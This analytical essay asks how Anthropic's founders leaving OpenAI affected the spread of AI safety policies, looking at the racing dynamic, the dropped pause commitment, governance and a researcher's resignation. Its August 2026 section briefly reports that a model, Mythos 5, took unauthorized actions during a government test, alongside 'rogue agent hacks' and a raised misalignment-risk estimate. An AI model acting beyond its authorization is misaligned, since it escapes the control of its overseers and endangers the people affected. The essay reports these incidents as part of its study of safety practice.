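KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* repeats the usual explanation that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety there and thought they could be more responsible. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to gather people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice, the attempt to change an organization from within.

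Amodei still hoped to influence OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risk from everyone's models by setting an example that other companies would feel pressure to match. He calls this a "race to the top".

Their departure must have weakened the cautious side at OpenAI, but it is hard to tell by how much. If 30 of 150 staff had been committed to more caution and 11 of them had left, the committed share would have fallen from 20% to just under 14% (19 of 139). The cautious side probably lost more influence than that, since those who left included the people in charge of research, safety and policy. Still, OpenAI later built new safety teams, including Superalignment.

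Anthropic also gave later dissenters somewhere to go. Jan Leike joined it within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in May 2024. A rival like this makes threats to resign more believable, but it also draws away the people most likely to complain, just as trucks drew away the Nigerian railways' most vocal customers.

### Who copied whom?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy from any company. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed and write that many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

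| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | Leading companies describe their safety practices at the UK government's request, and OpenAI announces its Preparedness team |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish such policies |
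| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline passes, with several companies publishing in the final weeks |
| July to December 2025 | The EU issues a code of practice under its AI Act, and the governors of California and New York sign laws that require such policies |

These dates are consistent with other companies copying Anthropic, but governments were asking for much the same thing. OpenAI announced its team the same week that companies responded to the British government's request. Google DeepMind took eight months, which is more than "a few", and published four days before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published after Seoul, so the promise they made there, or saw others make, probably influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

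The companies also heard from the same advisers. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked with the evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to companies. OpenAI might have adopted one even if Anthropic had never existed. But METR grew out of a research center that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021, so the shared advice came partly from other people who had left OpenAI.

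The content of the commitments is better evidence of influence than their dates. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them. These promises were close to what Anthropic and METR had proposed eight months earlier, and more specific than what governments had previously asked for. Most likely, the people who had left OpenAI contributed much of the text, though most of the pressure came from governments.

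The laws make part of this change hard to reverse, because a large developer in California can weaken its policy but must now have one.

Amodei gives a different account of how good practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He has a motive to believe this, and he gives no examples outsiders could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

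A recent case shows how quickly rivals can endorse a company's position on safety. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). OpenAI's practice is harder to credit to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already let METR's investigators into its offices in August, and less than three weeks after the essay it fired the researcher who was its contact for them.

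Looser rules may spread the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Six months later, OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework. This doesn't prove copying either, but if Anthropic's example helped spread the stricter rules, it may have helped spread this one too.

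### Did the founders speed up the race?

Critics of Anthropic point out that its founders had done as much as anyone to start the race. Four of the seven co-wrote a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and larger size. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei then pushed the company to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips was considered a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and not release it immediately, so that its lead would give it time to work on safety.

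GPT-3 helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. But by Hao's account, Google's and Meta's leaders fully committed only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about two years after Amodei left. The GPT-3 episode therefore counts against the founders' judgment more than against their decision to leave. If they had stayed, they might have slowed ChatGPT down or kept pushing for scale.

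The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic says it had a working chatbot in mid-2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The release of ChatGPT started one that November anyway, and Anthropic released its own model, Claude, the following March. By September 2026, Anthropic was helping to set the pace. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that announced the evaluators, that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, "including at Anthropic".

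Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but replies that a leading company can do more to raise the others' safety standards, and that the risk is lower than it would have been without Anthropic. He also thinks that stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian states. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practice, and draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practice far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can still set an example from second place.

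It is easy to state what they disagree about, though nobody has measured it. Let *s* be the proportion by which Anthropic's example reduces the risk at a given speed of development, and *a* the proportion by which the extra speed raises it. Anthropic makes the world safer only if

$$(1-s)(1+a) < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If better practices cut the risk by a quarter, a speed-up that raises it by more than a third outweighs the benefit. Most of the practices that demonstrably spread are written policies, which suggests that the reduction in risk is modest. But the increase from the speed-up could be small too, because OpenAI and Google would have raced each other even without Anthropic.

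### The promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The following changes most affect whether it could bind the company.

| Date | Change |
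| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Extends the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, and broadens the clause about competitors |
| March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that need the current one |
| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard must stop |
| February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and turns the strictest security standards into recommendations for the whole industry |
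| April 2026 | Lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, demand an external review of its risk reports |
| July 2026 | Guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The April change made the policy stricter. Three of the others loosened a requirement before it would have become difficult to meet. The May 2025 revision came eight days before Anthropic released the first model that had to meet the affected security standard. By early 2026, the company's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no way to meet the requirements in time without something close to a pause.

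Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. In 2024, for instance, it had finished a round of tests three days late and concluded that the short interval led to rushed work. But Thiokol and NASA also had a documented reason each time they accepted more damage to the O-rings.

Anthropic justified dropping the pause by arguing that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. In May 2025, it had responded to that uncertainty by adding safeguards, much as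 SUBSAFE counts a missing record against a part, but a pause would have been far more expensive.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

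Applied to pausing, Granovetter's threshold is the share of other companies that must pause before a given company does. A company that would pause regardless of what the others do has a threshold of zero. Anthropic's new commitment has a threshold of 100% unless it is well ahead. If every leading company adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause first. At least on paper, Anthropic is no longer a committed minority on pausing, though it remains one on its existing safeguards, which it still promises to keep regardless of its rivals.

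Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the clause about competitors already made the promise conditional. They also thought it more honest to drop a commitment than to keep one the company wouldn't follow, and they valued the new risk reports, which explain why Anthropic goes ahead. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard the commitments as broken.

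Google had deleted its pledge on weapons a year earlier. Both companies withdrew a written promise and cited competition. Anthropic gave a more detailed explanation and kept its current safeguards, but by the standard applied to Google, a safety norm is weak if it lasts only until it would stop the company.

At Anthropic, some of the people most committed to safety rewrote the rule themselves, and newcomers with different values don't seem to have caused the change. Karnofsky, who had helped invent this kind of policy, had argued inside the company for about a year that its old policy distorted its safety work. The dilution arithmetic for a growing company doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the original members never change their minds.

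### August 2026

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Anthropic's report also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

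One of those safeguards was a set of filters, introduced in May 2025, meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' conversations until April 2026, which works out to about 400,000 conversations a day for eleven months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to trace, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. But the filters were Anthropic's best example of a written rule that had changed practice.

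About two weeks after the report, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. If the pause began soon afterward, it probably overlapped with the statement that no pause was needed. The two can be reconciled because the risk report covered the period up to July 15, before Anthropic reported the incidents, but readers in mid-August would still have been left with the wrong impression.

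The pause is evidence of how Anthropic acts under pressure, since it was preparing for a stock market listing and no rule required it to stop. Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is also evidence, since it lost its government contracts as a result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry credited both companies' pauses to the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, but the incidents are a more obvious cause. Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the incidents and the petition, so concern inside the company must account for at least some of what it did.

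### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years, but only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he left two months before his first shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

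According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

Colleagues agreed with Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. KSL gives this figure as under 10%, but other accounts quote Hubinger's post as "greater than". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's post when he left OpenAI.

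The blogger paddo attributes that reach to the colleagues' replies and, following Mowshowitz, describes them as a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had kept quiet. That description fits only partly, because the fears weren't secret. Amodei had said in February that something would go wrong with someone's AI system, and several of Anthropic's founders had signed the July petition. But far more people now heard these fears from the staff.

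Amodei's essay about pacing appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and the next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Anthropic had already announced, about a week before the resignation, that it would say more on pacing in the coming weeks, so Coxon may not have prompted the essay, though he may have affected its timing or wording. The essay did not adopt Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

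Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and people with that kind of access can embarrass a company, so paddo is too harsh in saying that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The public argument is itself a result. Anthropic's policy forbids agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, whereas the Google DeepMind employment contract that Sofia Liguori published in October barred researchers for life from criticizing the company. The founders' frankness about danger seems to have survived growth better than their willingness to stop.

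### Who could stop Anthropic?

Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the argument for going ahead rests largely on other companies' models being dangerous anyway. This resembles NASA's arrangement more than the Navy's, because the person responsible for the business can also accept the risk. METR, an outside organization, has reviewed parts of the risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but calls for larger and better surveys of how Anthropic's staff use the models.

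According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, a majority of the company's board is elected by a trust whose members are barred from directly holding its stock. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to keep or drop a safety rule.

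It is uncertain how strong a check the trust is on the founders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* quotes an earlier assessment that the trust's influence is limited because the directors it picks will face much the same incentives as the other directors. Anthropic's directors could also face a threat of mass resignation like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, especially from employees whose wealth is in the company's stock.

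The structure also makes it hard to tell whether caution has become a shared expectation at Anthropic or is still the founders' personal policy. At the elevator company, one could test this by checking whether releases were still held when the nine engineers were away. That test hasn't been possible at Anthropic because its founders have never been away. Their controlling vote lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.
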